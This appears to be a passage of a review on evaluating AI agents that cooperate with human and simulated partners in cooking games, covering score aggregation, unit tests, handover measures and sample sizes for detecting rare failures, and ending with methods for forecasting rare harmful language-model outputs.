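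To see how large the problem was, they collected 100 runs of each of five methods on 26 games and drew small samples from them. The median score varied so much between samples that a reliable comparison needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. A method can also score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median. A single game can dominate the mean, however. On James Bond, two methods scored more than 50 times as much as an average human player.

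The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, is a compromise between the mean and the median. Extreme scores affect it less than they affect the mean, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few very high scores can make an agent's typical performance look better than it is.

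Wang and colleagues adopted the method for ZSC-Eval, citing its statistical reliability, but applied it across partners. With 20 partners, this drops the five lowest scores. An agent could serve no soup with five partners in every training run and have the same interquartile mean as if it had done fairly well with them. In the invented example, A could fail with a second partner and still get a perfect 100, but a third failure would lower its score to 90.

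Leaving out a bad run is easier to defend than leaving out a bad partner. A developer can repeat a failed training run and release the better agent, so users never have to deal with the failure. But a user whose habits the agent can't handle will have the same trouble in every game. ZSC-Eval also chooses partners who need different kinds of help, so the missing quarter of the scores may well come from those who need help the agent can't give. And because each agent's lowest scores are dropped, two agents being compared may be judged on different partners.

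Wang and colleagues say that a single score cannot fully capture how much results vary between partners. They recommend adding a confidence interval and the interquartile range, the range of the middle half of the scores. For A, both ends of that range are 100, so it still doesn't reflect the tenth partner's score.

The original use has a milder form of the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues pool all runs on all games, so the result can leave out a game on which a method always fails. They noticed that some newer Atari methods looked better on the interquartile mean but worse on the *optimality gap*, which measures how far scores fall short of a target and ignores any amount above it. They recommend reporting both measures. With a target of 80 points, the average shortfall is 8 for A and 0 for B.

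### What normalising corrects and what it distorts

A low return can result from a bad agent or a weak partner. In *CooT*'s version of Coordination Ring, the best responses earn between 40 and 140 points with the nine partners who can score at all. A score of 40 is therefore the best possible with one partner but less than a third of the best possible with another. *JaxAHT* normalises returns for this reason.

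Normalising also makes scores from different kitchens comparable. In the study by Wang, Chuang and colleagues, an agent that imitated best responses earned 109 points in Asymmetric Advantages, while the new agent earned 46 in a ring kitchen with several recipes. Their normalised scores were close, at 0.53 and 0.50.

Normalising makes the same loss count for more with a weak partner. Suppose an agent earns 20 points with a partner whose limit is 40, and 100 with a partner whose limit is 140. The agent does worse with the first partner by normalised return (0.50 against 0.71), but worse with the second by regret (40 points against 20). Losing one soup (20 points) halves the score with the weak partner, while losing two reduces the score with the strong one by less than a third. Which partner matters more depends on whether the developer cares about the number of soups lost or about each partner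 getting a fair share of what they could achieve.

Dividing by the best response's return also causes problems in games with penalties, such as OvercookedV2. If the best response earns 2 points after deductions, an agent that earns −20 has a normalised return of −10, and this one score can outweigh the scores with all other partners in the mean. The agent's regret with that partner is 22 points, which is about the points for one soup.

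### When the estimated best response is too weak

Calculating normalised return or regret requires the best response's return, which researchers usually estimate from trained agents. No agent can do better on average than the true best response, so any error in the estimate, apart from luck in the test games, makes it too low.

Some agents in the *JaxAHT* benchmark beat such estimates. The library's best-response agents trained from scratch for 10 million steps, while the benchmark's agents trained for at least 30 million. Villin and colleagues also trained their best responses for 10 million steps in a cooking game, while the agents they were evaluating trained for up to 40 million. A best response has a simpler task because it plays with only one partner, but if that partner is difficult, it may earn so few rewards at first that it never learns what to do. The library's estimates are exact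 only for some hand-written partners in the food-gathering game, for which a programmer can write the ideal teammate.

In the example, the true best response earns 90 points with partner 10. The table shows the results of underestimating this score as 40 or 10.

| Estimate for partner 10 | A, mean normalised return | B, mean normalised return | A, maximum regret | B, maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
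| 90 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 90 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.52 | 10 | 20 |

With an estimate of 40, B's normalised return with partner 10 is 80/40, or 2, and B overtakes A on the mean. With an estimate of 10, A wins on maximum regret, although it still earns nothing with partner 10. Low estimates inflate the normalised scores of agents that do well with a partner and understate the regret of agents that do badly.

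The errors in these estimates are probably largest for the partners who are hardest to learn to work with, and a worst-case test depends on those partners most. Uneven errors can change the ranking, whereas if every estimate were too low by the same percentage, all normalised scores would rise in proportion and the ranking would stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar effect in a set of games called Procgen, where papers often divide each score by that of PPO, a standard training algorithm. A few of the resulting scores were very high, so a small number of games largely decided the mean. *JaxAHT* uses PPO to train its best responses, as do Villin and colleagues.

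A simple correction is to replace an estimate with the higher score whenever any agent beats it. *JaxAHT* did this before calculating its benchmark results. In the example, B's 80 points would raise the estimate for partner 10 to 80, and A's maximum regret would go back up to 80. But an agent's score then depends on which other agents took part, so a published regret can grow when somebody trains a better agent.

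The correction does not help when every agent fails with a partner. If the best response has also failed to learn, the partner looks impossible to work with, every agent's regret is zero, and a normalised score leaves the partner out. This may have happened with one of the three partners that Wang, Chuang and colleagues excluded. That partner plays in Asymmetric Advantages, where the best responses to the other nine partners earn between 80 and 220 points. According to Wang and colleagues, each cook in this kitchen can make and deliver soup without help. The partner might still ruin the game by misusing the two shared pots, but it is at least as likely that the best response never learned to cook.

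*ConventionPlay* estimates the best possible return with each partner without training a new best response for every one. For its simplest partners, it uses the return a partner earns when paired with a copy of itself. For partners who know several conventions, it uses the best return that any policy following one of those conventions earns with them. This takes less compute, but the estimate can be too low, because a partner's ideal teammate may be quite unlike the partner and may follow none of the conventions in the collection.

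### Showing more than one number

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the score for every partner. With 20 or 30 partners, the list fits on a page, and readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer. Researchers should also list the estimated best-response return for each partner and explain how they obtained it.

Longer lists are hard to read, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting them as a *performance profile*, a curve that shows what fraction of the results are above each possible score. A's curve stays at 0.9 from 0 points until just below 100, and B's stays at 1 until just below 80. Each then drops to 0. The curves show that A fails with a tenth of its partners and that B never scores above 80. If one agent's curve is never below another's, that agent does at least as well on the mean, the interquartile mean, the minimum and the tail average, so there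 is no need to choose among them. But curves often cross. On the Atari games, a method called IQN had a larger share of results above twice the human level than a method called Rainbow, while Rainbow had the larger share above lower thresholds.

A profile does not identify the partners, so readers need the full list of scores to calculate regret or tell whether two agents fail with the same partners. Wang, Chuang and colleagues published part of such a list in an appendix, for an agent trained by Hidden-utility Self-Play that kept learning during the test. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the agent averaged about 7 points a game with two of the partners, or roughly one soup every three games, and about 38 with two others. Readers can't tell whether the first two partners were difficult or the agent played badly with them, because the partner numbers don't match those in the paper's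 list of best-response returns.

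## Failures that average reward did not reveal

Scores for each partner show which partners an agent does badly with, but not why. The agent may be unable to work with that kind of partner, or it may get stuck in certain situations whoever the partner is. A good score can also hide a problem if the partner did all the work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) reported the first direct test of how much average reward misses.

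### Unit tests for cooperation

Software developers have a similar problem with programs that give the right output for nearly every input but fail on a few. They use *unit tests*, which pair a particular input with the output the program should give. For example, a test of a calendar program might check that the day after 28 February 2028 is 29 February.

Knott and colleagues wrote tests like this for Overcooked. Each puts the agent in a chosen situation with a chosen partner, and the agent passes if it does the obviously right thing within a time limit. They had first tried pairing their agents with people, but the people differed so much that only a huge sample would have given clear results. They also decided against using an adversary to search for failures, because it could simply block the serving counter.

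| Category | Situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A soup is on a counter | Deliver it |
| Unusual state | A dish or onion the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| Unusual state | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| Unusual state | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Play as normal |
| Unusual state | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Play as normal |
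| Unusual partner | The partner blocks the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Unusual partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Unusual partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Unusual partner, memory needed | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Unusual partner, memory needed | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

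In the tests of unusual states, the right action is much the same whoever the partner is, but in the tests of unusual partners it depends on how the partner behaves. For example, a partner carrying a soup may insist on delivering it even though the agent is in the way, so the agent has to move. The memory tests add partners that the agent can't recognise from a single moment. A cook who is standing still may be about to move, so the agent can tell only after several steps that the person has stopped playing and that it should deliver the soup itself.

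The researchers first listed situations a good cook should be able to handle. They then got ideas for more tests by watching trained agents play and by playing with them in deliberately odd ways. They wrote several versions of each test with the players and objects in slightly different places, because a trained agent can pass a test when it starts on one square and fail when it starts on the next.

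They developed this method in the original kitchens, then designed four new ones to check that it worked elsewhere too. Bottleneck has a narrow passage that only one cook can use at a time. Room is large and empty. In Center Objects, the quickest way to move things is through the middle, where there is usually space for only one cook. In Center Pots, the cooks have to walk around the pots.

The researchers checked that the tests were reasonable by giving them to a hand-designed planner, which lists the jobs to be done, chooses one and works out how to do it. The planner passed 86% of the tests of unusual states, 95% of the tests of unusual partners and 75% of the memory tests. It has almost no memory (it only detects when it has been stuck for a while), so an agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without remembering what its partner did.

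### Test scores and average reward

Knott and colleagues trained their agents with two types of simulated human. *Imitators* learned to copy recorded human play, and *human-like planners* worked like the hand-designed one but also paused, hesitated and made mistakes. The researchers varied the number and type of these partners, and began training games from either the normal starting position or a state taken from a recorded game between two people.

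They trained each kind of agent five times, ran 50 trials on the tests and scored the agents by the proportion they passed. They compared this score with the *validation reward*, the agent's average reward with 20 partners it had not trained with. Ten of these partners were imitators trained on a separate set of human games, and ten were human-like planners.

No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. Starting training from states taken from human games raised nearly all test scores, but validation reward stayed level for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners. A developer looking only at average reward would have seen no reason to make this change.

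When the researchers replaced a group of 20 imitators with a mix of ten imitators and ten planners, validation reward rose significantly but test scores stayed about the same. Validation reward probably rose because the validation partners were the same mixture, so they resembled the partners in the mixed training group. The average over four kitchens also did not show that the whole gain came from one of them, Bottleneck.

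The two measures differ most for the simulated humans themselves. The table compares the best imitator in each kitchen with the planner that best fitted the human records.

| Simulated human | Validation reward | Unusual states | Unusual partners | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Human-like planner | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The planner's average reward is only 8% higher, but it passes almost four times as many of the tests of unusual states. People would presumably pass most of these tests, since the researchers chose situations where the right action is obvious to a person. Imitators are therefore poor stand-ins for people in unusual situations, even if they play much like people the rest of the time.

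The two measures sometimes agreed. Training with 20 imitators instead of one raised both, while training with a group of planners instead of one either made no difference or lowered both. Both rose slowly as the group of planners grew, up to 500. Such agreement is expected when a change makes an agent a better or worse cook in general. The tests are most useful when a change helps in rare situations but not in common ones.

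### What the tests leave out

Knott and colleagues chose the tests by hand, so a perfect score would not rule out failures that nobody thought of. The tests also do not reflect how much harm a failure does or how often each situation occurs, so a score of 65% does not mean an agent will fail in 35% of real games.

The researchers left out situations in which the right action was unclear. For example, if a soup needs both an onion and a dish and the partner is holding nothing, the agent could reasonably fetch either one, depending on what the partner prefers. Clashes of convention happen in this kind of situation, so the tests probably miss many of them. Knott and colleagues suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions.

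Average test scores can also hide failures. In Center Pots, starting from human game states made agents trained with a planner worse at handling unusual partners, even though the average score over the four kitchens improved. The researchers call their conclusions about particular training methods preliminary, but they are more confident that the tests provide information that average reward does not.

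### When one partner supplies most of the score

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for individual partners, so readers can see what makes up each average. The paper tested agents with four scripted cooks, each of which did only part of the job. Its version of Overcooked rewards players for completing individual steps as well as for delivering soup, so a team can earn a low positive score without delivering any soup.

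The table compares agents trained with three groups of practice partners. The first group came from ordinary self-play. The second came from CoMeDi, which produces partners with different conventions, and the third came from PopGen, which uses a language model to write partners with different habits.

| Partner in the test | Self-play partners | CoMeDi partners | PopGen partners |
|---|---|---|---|
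| Only loads the pot | 12 | 11 | 36 |
| Loads and starts the pot | 242 | 81 | 341 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 0 | 141 | 53 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 0 | 112 | 53 |
| Mean | 63 | 86 | 121 |

The agent trained with self-play partners got about 95% of its points with one cook. Its practice partners had mostly handled the onions, so it never learned to put onions in the pot. When it was paired with a partner who only served soup, neither of them loaded the pot and the team scored nothing.

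The agent trained with PopGen's partners had the highest mean reward, but the CoMeDi agent earned more than twice as much with each of the two cooks who serve. The CoMeDi agent is therefore the better choice for a user who prefers serving.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* that the best agent can also depend on the partner's skill. Their method, COLE, gives an agent extra practice with partners that are hard to cooperate with. One version practised only with partners chosen this way, and another spent a quarter of its practice in self-play. They tested both versions with a human proxy, which they considered moderately skilled, and with agents they called experts, which came from four other training methods.

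In Forced Coordination, the version without self-play did slightly better with the human proxy, but it earned 46 points with the experts, while the version with self-play earned 86. A developer who tested only with the proxy would have chosen the agent that did much worse with skilled partners. Agents in ZSC-Eval also fell furthest short of the best response when their partners were skilled.

In one recording, an expert had picked up a plate and was trying to reach the pots, but the agent was going for a plate too and stood in the way. They blocked each other for about 11 seconds, and the expert needed another seven to reach the pots, which took up about 18 seconds of a one-minute game. Knott and colleagues test for this kind of failure by checking whether an agent moves out of its partner's way.

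*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then tested COLE agents with people. Each of 130 students played with a COLE agent and one trained with another method. In Coordination Ring, COLE did slightly worse than Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which encourages practice partners to behave differently from one another. The MEP agent always went anticlockwise, so people quickly learned to work around it. The MEP agent did worse with the human proxy, which could not adapt in the same way.

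People can raise an agent's score by adapting to its habits, as Carroll and colleagues suspected happened in their experiment. Li and colleagues excluded 18 of the 148 people they recruited, some for incomplete answers and others for giving negative ratings, such as zero for everything. Excluding them may have removed some of the worst experiences, as may the filters in other studies.

Li and colleagues also argue that a rising average can hide a growing inability to cooperate. They saved copies of an MEP agent during training and paired them with one another. The mean reward kept rising, but after a while many copies scored highest with older versions instead of the newest one. This is limited evidence of failure. Suppose one older agent earns 100 points with partner A and 0 with partner B, and another older agent does the reverse. A new agent that earns 80 with both is neither partner's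 best match, even though it is the only one that works well with both.

### When the situation causes the failure

An agent's score with the same partner can also depend on where it starts. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Li and colleagues found that agents from the four methods other than COLE earned about a third as much in the left half as in the right half when paired with the human proxy. COLE's agent earned 142 points on the left and 155 on the right.

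If an agent earns 50 points on the left side and 150 on the right, its average is 100, a score it doesn't earn on either side. A robot fixed to the left of a workbench would get the lower score every time.

Failures that depend on the situation can look like failures to cooperate. Gessler and colleagues show this with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, one with an odd number and one with an even number, and the animal determines which of them lights up. The other player sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The lit bulb reveals the animal whichever button is pressed, so the players do not need a convention.

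Ten pairs trained by self-play failed when the researchers swapped partners between them. Each guesser had seen only the bulbs that its own partner's usual buttons lit. A guesser trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. A table of scores would make the self-play guessers' failures look like a problem with particular partners, but they failed because they had never seen some of the bulbs.

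In Gessler and colleagues' Overcooked experiment, varied starting states more than doubled the average cross-play score in Counter Circuit, whereas starting from human game states left Knott and colleagues' validation reward about the same or lowered it. The choice of test partners may explain the difference, because practising for a situation can raise the average only if the test partners bring that situation about. Gessler and colleagues collected their starting states from games between the same agents that they later paired in the test, so those situations were likely to come up again. Knott and colleagues took theirs from games between people but measured average reward with programs as partners, so those situations may have come up less often.

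Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a foraging game where two players earn a reward when both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. They separately varied whether the agent's partner was familiar and whether the goals were in familiar places.

Agents that had always trained with the goals in the same places failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with a range of partners. An agent that had trained by self-play with the goals in many places coped with new places but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the places were new, it earned about half as much reward as an agent that had trained with varied partners and varied places. Averaging over all four combinations of familiar or new partners and familiar or new places would hide whether an agent needed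 more practice with other partners or in other situations.

### Good scores without cooperation

A team can score well in every game even if the agent contributes little. In Counter Circuit, for example, one cook can make soup alone while the other stands aside. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the players relied on each other.

The researchers describe each action by what must be true before it and what it changes. For example, putting an onion on the counter makes it possible for the other player to pick it up. If the other player then does so, the two actions count as a handover. They call a handover *constructive* if the object eventually contributes to the goal and the players aren't just passing it back and forth.

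In Counter Circuit, the first test paired agents with a scripted cook that put onions on the central counter for the agent to use. COLE's agent ignored 89% of these offers, and the team averaged 0.6 constructive handovers a game, compared with the 4.4 expected if both players had followed the plan. The team still earned 36 points. Agents trained by Hidden-utility Self-Play and Fictitious Co-Play ignored every offer and scored nothing, so average reward would have revealed their failure.

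Teams can also get the same reward in very different ways. When paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, the COLE and Hidden-utility Self-Play agents both earned 120 points. The COLE pair made 10.2 constructive handovers a game, compared with 1.8 for the Hidden-utility Self-Play pair.

The study had 36 human participants, five of them in a pilot. The table gives average results in Counter Circuit, where handovers are optional, and Forced Coordination, where they are necessary. An ignored offer is an object that the person made available and the agent did not use.

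| Agent | Kitchen | Reward | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | Counter Circuit | 41 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Counter Circuit | 23 | 1.0 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | Forced Coordination | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
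| Fictitious Co-Play | Forced Coordination | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between reward and constructive handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Squaring these figures shows that about 66% of the variation in reward is associated with handovers in the first kitchen and about 4% in the second.

The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is less informative than it looks, because counting handovers in this kitchen is almost the same as counting soups. Each soup requires four handovers across the counter, three for onions and one for a dish. COLE's 57 points correspond to about 2.8 soups, which would require 11.2 handovers, close to the 11.4 in the table. The other agents' figures also come to about four handovers per soup.

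The weak correlation in Counter Circuit is the more useful finding, since it means that reward in that layout is a poor indicator of whether the players are helping each other. It is weaker evidence that the agents were bad partners, because the researchers count putting an onion on the counter as an offer, when the person may only have wanted to free their hands. They also leave out help that does not involve passing an object, such as stepping aside, and two cooks who work separately may have divided the job sensibly.

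Biswas and colleagues also added a reward for constructive handovers during training. The resulting agents made more constructive handovers but earned about the same task reward as agents trained in the usual way. A developer who looked only at task reward would have missed the difference.

*Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a team is worthwhile. The team must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, since equalling the better of the two does not justify the effort of coordinating. The paper also counts how often the person has to intervene, because a good result can take a lot of human work. To apply this to Overcooked, evaluators would record how many points each person earns without a working partner. If someone who can earn 80 points alone earns 76 with an agent, the agent has made the result worse, even if 76 is the highest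 average in the table.

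## How many partners it takes to notice a rare failure

Knott and colleagues tested for failures they had thought of. Developers rarely know in advance which users an agent will fail with, so if they rely on volunteers, they need to recruit enough to include some of these users by chance.

Suppose a fraction p of all users belong to a type the agent can't work with. A person picked at random has a probability of 1 − p of not belonging to that type. If the developer picks n people independently, the probability that none of them belongs to it is (1 − p)^n. The probability of including at least one is therefore

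1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 participants and a type that makes up 5% of users, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

| People tested | 5% type | 1% type | 0.1% type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 130 | 99.9% | 73% | 12% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

For a 95% chance of including at least one person of a given type, a developer needs 59 people if that type makes up 5% of users, 299 if it makes up 1%, and 2,995 if it makes up 0.1%.

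The formula assumes that the participants are a random sample of future users, but most studies recruit students. If the agent fails with people over 70, testing more students won't reveal it.

### What a test without failures shows

An agent that does well with all 20 participants may still fail with many users. The usual way to say how many is to find the failure rate at which a test with no failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

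p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails with none of the 20 people who test it, it could still fail with up to 14% of users, or about one in seven, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 26% for 10 people and 2.3% for 130. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples.

Here n is the number of people, so extra games with the same person don't increase it. Published safety tests of AI models often count other things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several developers' reports of zero or nearly zero successes on dangerous tasks. An OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at one task, an Anthropic result counts different tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. None of these counts can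 simply replace n in the formula. A 0% reported without the number of trials may also have been rounded down from a small positive rate.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies similar bounds for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, therefore presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as a conditional calculation rather than a finding about the systems.

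### What three studies with people could detect

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) compares agents from four training methods in five kitchens that the agents had not trained in. The researchers measured the agents' average reward with 20 students and asked the students to rank them. The new method had the highest average in every kitchen except the hardest, and the paper concludes that it was robust to "diverse human partners". The study was suited to comparing averages and preferences, but it could easily have missed a rare failure. If the new method's agent failed with 5% of people, there was a 36% chance that the study included no one from that group. Even if it included one, a score of zero with that student would have lowered the average by only about 5%.

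Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested a method that steers a team towards patterns of play that have worked well before. Thirty people took part, ten playing individually with the agents and 20 in two-person teams. Each person or team played one game with each of three agents in each of three kitchens. The researchers compared the agents' scores within each person or team, which removes differences in skill between participants and makes a consistent difference between agents easier to detect.

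In a kitchen called Pipeline, people who played alone with the new agent averaged 251 points, compared with 174 with a rival called GAMMA. The p-value, corrected for two comparisons, was 0.0039. If the test was two-sided, this is the lowest possible value with ten people, so all ten must have scored higher with the new agent. Ten people were therefore enough to show a consistent advantage over GAMMA in this kitchen, but even if the agent had done well with all of them, it could still fail with up to 26% of users.

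With two-person teams, rare combinations are even harder to find than rare people. If a type makes up 5% of users, ten random teams have a 64% chance of including at least one such person, the same as 20 individuals. But if the agent fails only when both teammates are of that type, just one random team in 400 will reveal the failure, and ten teams have only a 2.5% chance of including such a pair. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that their study is limited in size.

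In the COLE study, Li and colleagues compared agents on average reward and on 130 students' opinions of the teamwork, the agent's contribution and its intentions. Each student played with the COLE agent and one of four rivals, chosen at random, for one game each per kitchen. The COLE agent met all 130 students, but each rival met only about 32. If a type of user makes up 1% of the population, the COLE agent had a 73% chance of meeting at least one, and each rival had about a 28% chance.

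If the COLE agent had done well with all 130 partners, the bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. But the researchers excluded 12% of the people they recruited, so the bound would apply only to people like those they kept.

### Telling a bad pairing from bad luck

Even if a study includes a difficult partner, one or two games may not be enough to recognise the problem. Suppose an agent averages 80 points with ordinary partners and 60 with a difficult type, and single-game scores have a standard deviation of 25. About one ordinary partner in five will score 60 or less in a single game. In a study of 130 people, that is about 27 people, while a type that makes up 1% of users will contribute only one or two. The researchers couldn't tell from the scores which low results came from the difficult type.

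If each person plays 25 games, the standard error of their average drops to 25/√25, or 5 points. Only about 2% of ordinary partners will then average below 70, the halfway point. Among 130 people, about three will still look like the difficult type by chance.

An agent may also fail in only some of its games with a given type of partner. If it fails in one game out of three with a type that makes up 5% of users, a study in which 20 people play one game each has a 29% chance of seeing the failure. Five games each would raise that to 59%. More games per person can't raise it above 64%, because 36% of such samples include no one of that type.

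Scores can also vary between training runs. In Forced Coordination, Li and colleagues tested one version of COLE with a human proxy, starting on the right-hand side. It averaged 27 points over five training runs, with a spread of about 27 between runs. Researchers who test only one trained agent can't tell whether a bad result is typical of the method.

### Why the lowest score is a poor estimate

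Suppose an agent has a true average of 80 points with each of ten partners, and each measured average has a standard error of 5 points. Chance will make some measured averages too high and others too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the ten will be about 72 on average. A developer who reports that score as the worst case will understate the agent's performance by about eight points and wrongly conclude that one partner is harder to work with than the others.

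The error grows with the number of partners, because each partner adds another chance of an unusually low score. The tail average depends much less on how many partners there are, because it always covers the same fraction of them.

| Partners, all with a true score of 80 | Expected lowest score | Expected average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| 20 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| 100 | 67.5 | 73.1 |

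The difference in the number of partners would distort a comparison of lowest scores in the COLE study. Suppose all the agents were equally good with everyone, with a true average of 80 points and a standard deviation of 25 between single games. The lowest score in a kitchen would be about 15 among COLE's 130 partners and about 28 among a rival's 32. COLE would look worse only because more people played with it.

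When partners really differ, adding more of them also lowers the true minimum, because a larger set is more likely to include a difficult one. The observed minimum is therefore usually below the true minimum for the partners tested, but it can be far above the true minimum for users in general if the sample missed the worst kind of partner.

### Better estimates of the worst case

The simplest correction is to play a second set of games with the partner who seemed worst and report only the new score. In the example with ten equal partners, the second score will average about 80. The new score can be too high, because the partner with the lowest first score may not be the worst. On average, then, the true minimum for the tested partners lies between the two scores. Retesting the lowest three or four partners reduces the risk of picking the wrong one. Retesting is easy with programs, but people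 who return for a second session have had practice and may play differently.

Agents being compared should also face the same number of partners, preferably the same ones, for the same number of games. If one agent has already played with more partners than another, researchers can repeatedly draw random groups of its partners, each the same size as the other agent's group, and average the lowest score from each draw.

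Tail averages are steadier than the minimum, but they can hide a rare failure. If an agent scores 0 with one partner in 100 and 80 with the rest, its average over the worst fifth of partners is 76.

When developers know which users might have trouble, they can recruit more of them than a random sample would include and then reweight the results to estimate the overall average. Suppose 5% of users have never played a video game, and a study recruits ten of them and ten other people. If the agent averages 20 points with the newcomers and 80 with the others, the plain mean is 50. Weighting each group by its share of users gives 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 80, or 77. The study estimates the average for all users and includes ten results from a group that a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of missing entirely. But this works only for types of user the developer already suspects, so finding unknown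 ones takes a deliberate search for partners with whom the agent does badly.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to measure how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. For example, an answer that is 50 times as likely from the altered model counts for one fiftieth. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of containing any harmful answers. The method needs access to the model's internal workings and a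 reliable way to recognise harmful answers.

One example of a difficult type may not represent the others. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from less than one in a million to 19%.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

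A chat assistant may answer billions of requests after being tested on a few thousand. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the simplest forecast, which multiplies the failure rate in the test by the expected number of requests. This assumes that failures are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the test found no failures, the forecast is zero for any number of requests. But at 95% confidence, a test of 299 requests with no failures is still compatible with about 10,000 failures in a million requests.

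In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. They start with the probability p of a harmful answer to each request and forecast the highest p among n requests.

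1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the fraction S of requests that score above each one.
3. Fit a straight line to these points, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that one request in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value statistics, the study of the highest and lowest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in such a sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S is almost a straight line at high scores.

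Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Those two scores correspond to a 0.06% and a 1.1% probability of a harmful answer. If the line stays straight, each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the highest score by 0.5. The riskiest of 10,000 requests will then have about a 6.6% probability of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 19%.

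Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

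However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by more than three on average. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that counted a wider range of answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

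Such forecasts can fail even if every request comes from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecasts assume the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of request that cause the highest risks. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including at least one of these, but a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance. If the test misses them, the line describes only the safer prompts and can badly underestimate the danger. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

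Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to an agent that had to reach a goal in a small grid world, with regret as the risk score. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a test with 96 layouts usually included none of these. They trained the agent to make its worst results easier to predict, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. The highest regret also fell to less than a third of its earlier value. But predictability alone doesn't make a system safer. When a language model had to keep a password secret, a version of this training without safeguards made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

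The same calculation could forecast an agent's highest regret over thousands of partners, but it would suit generated partners better than human volunteers. It requires a precise score for each partner, which takes many games. It also fits the line to the ten worst scores, which would be half the scores in a study with 20 people.

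## Arguments for and against judging an agent by its worst partner

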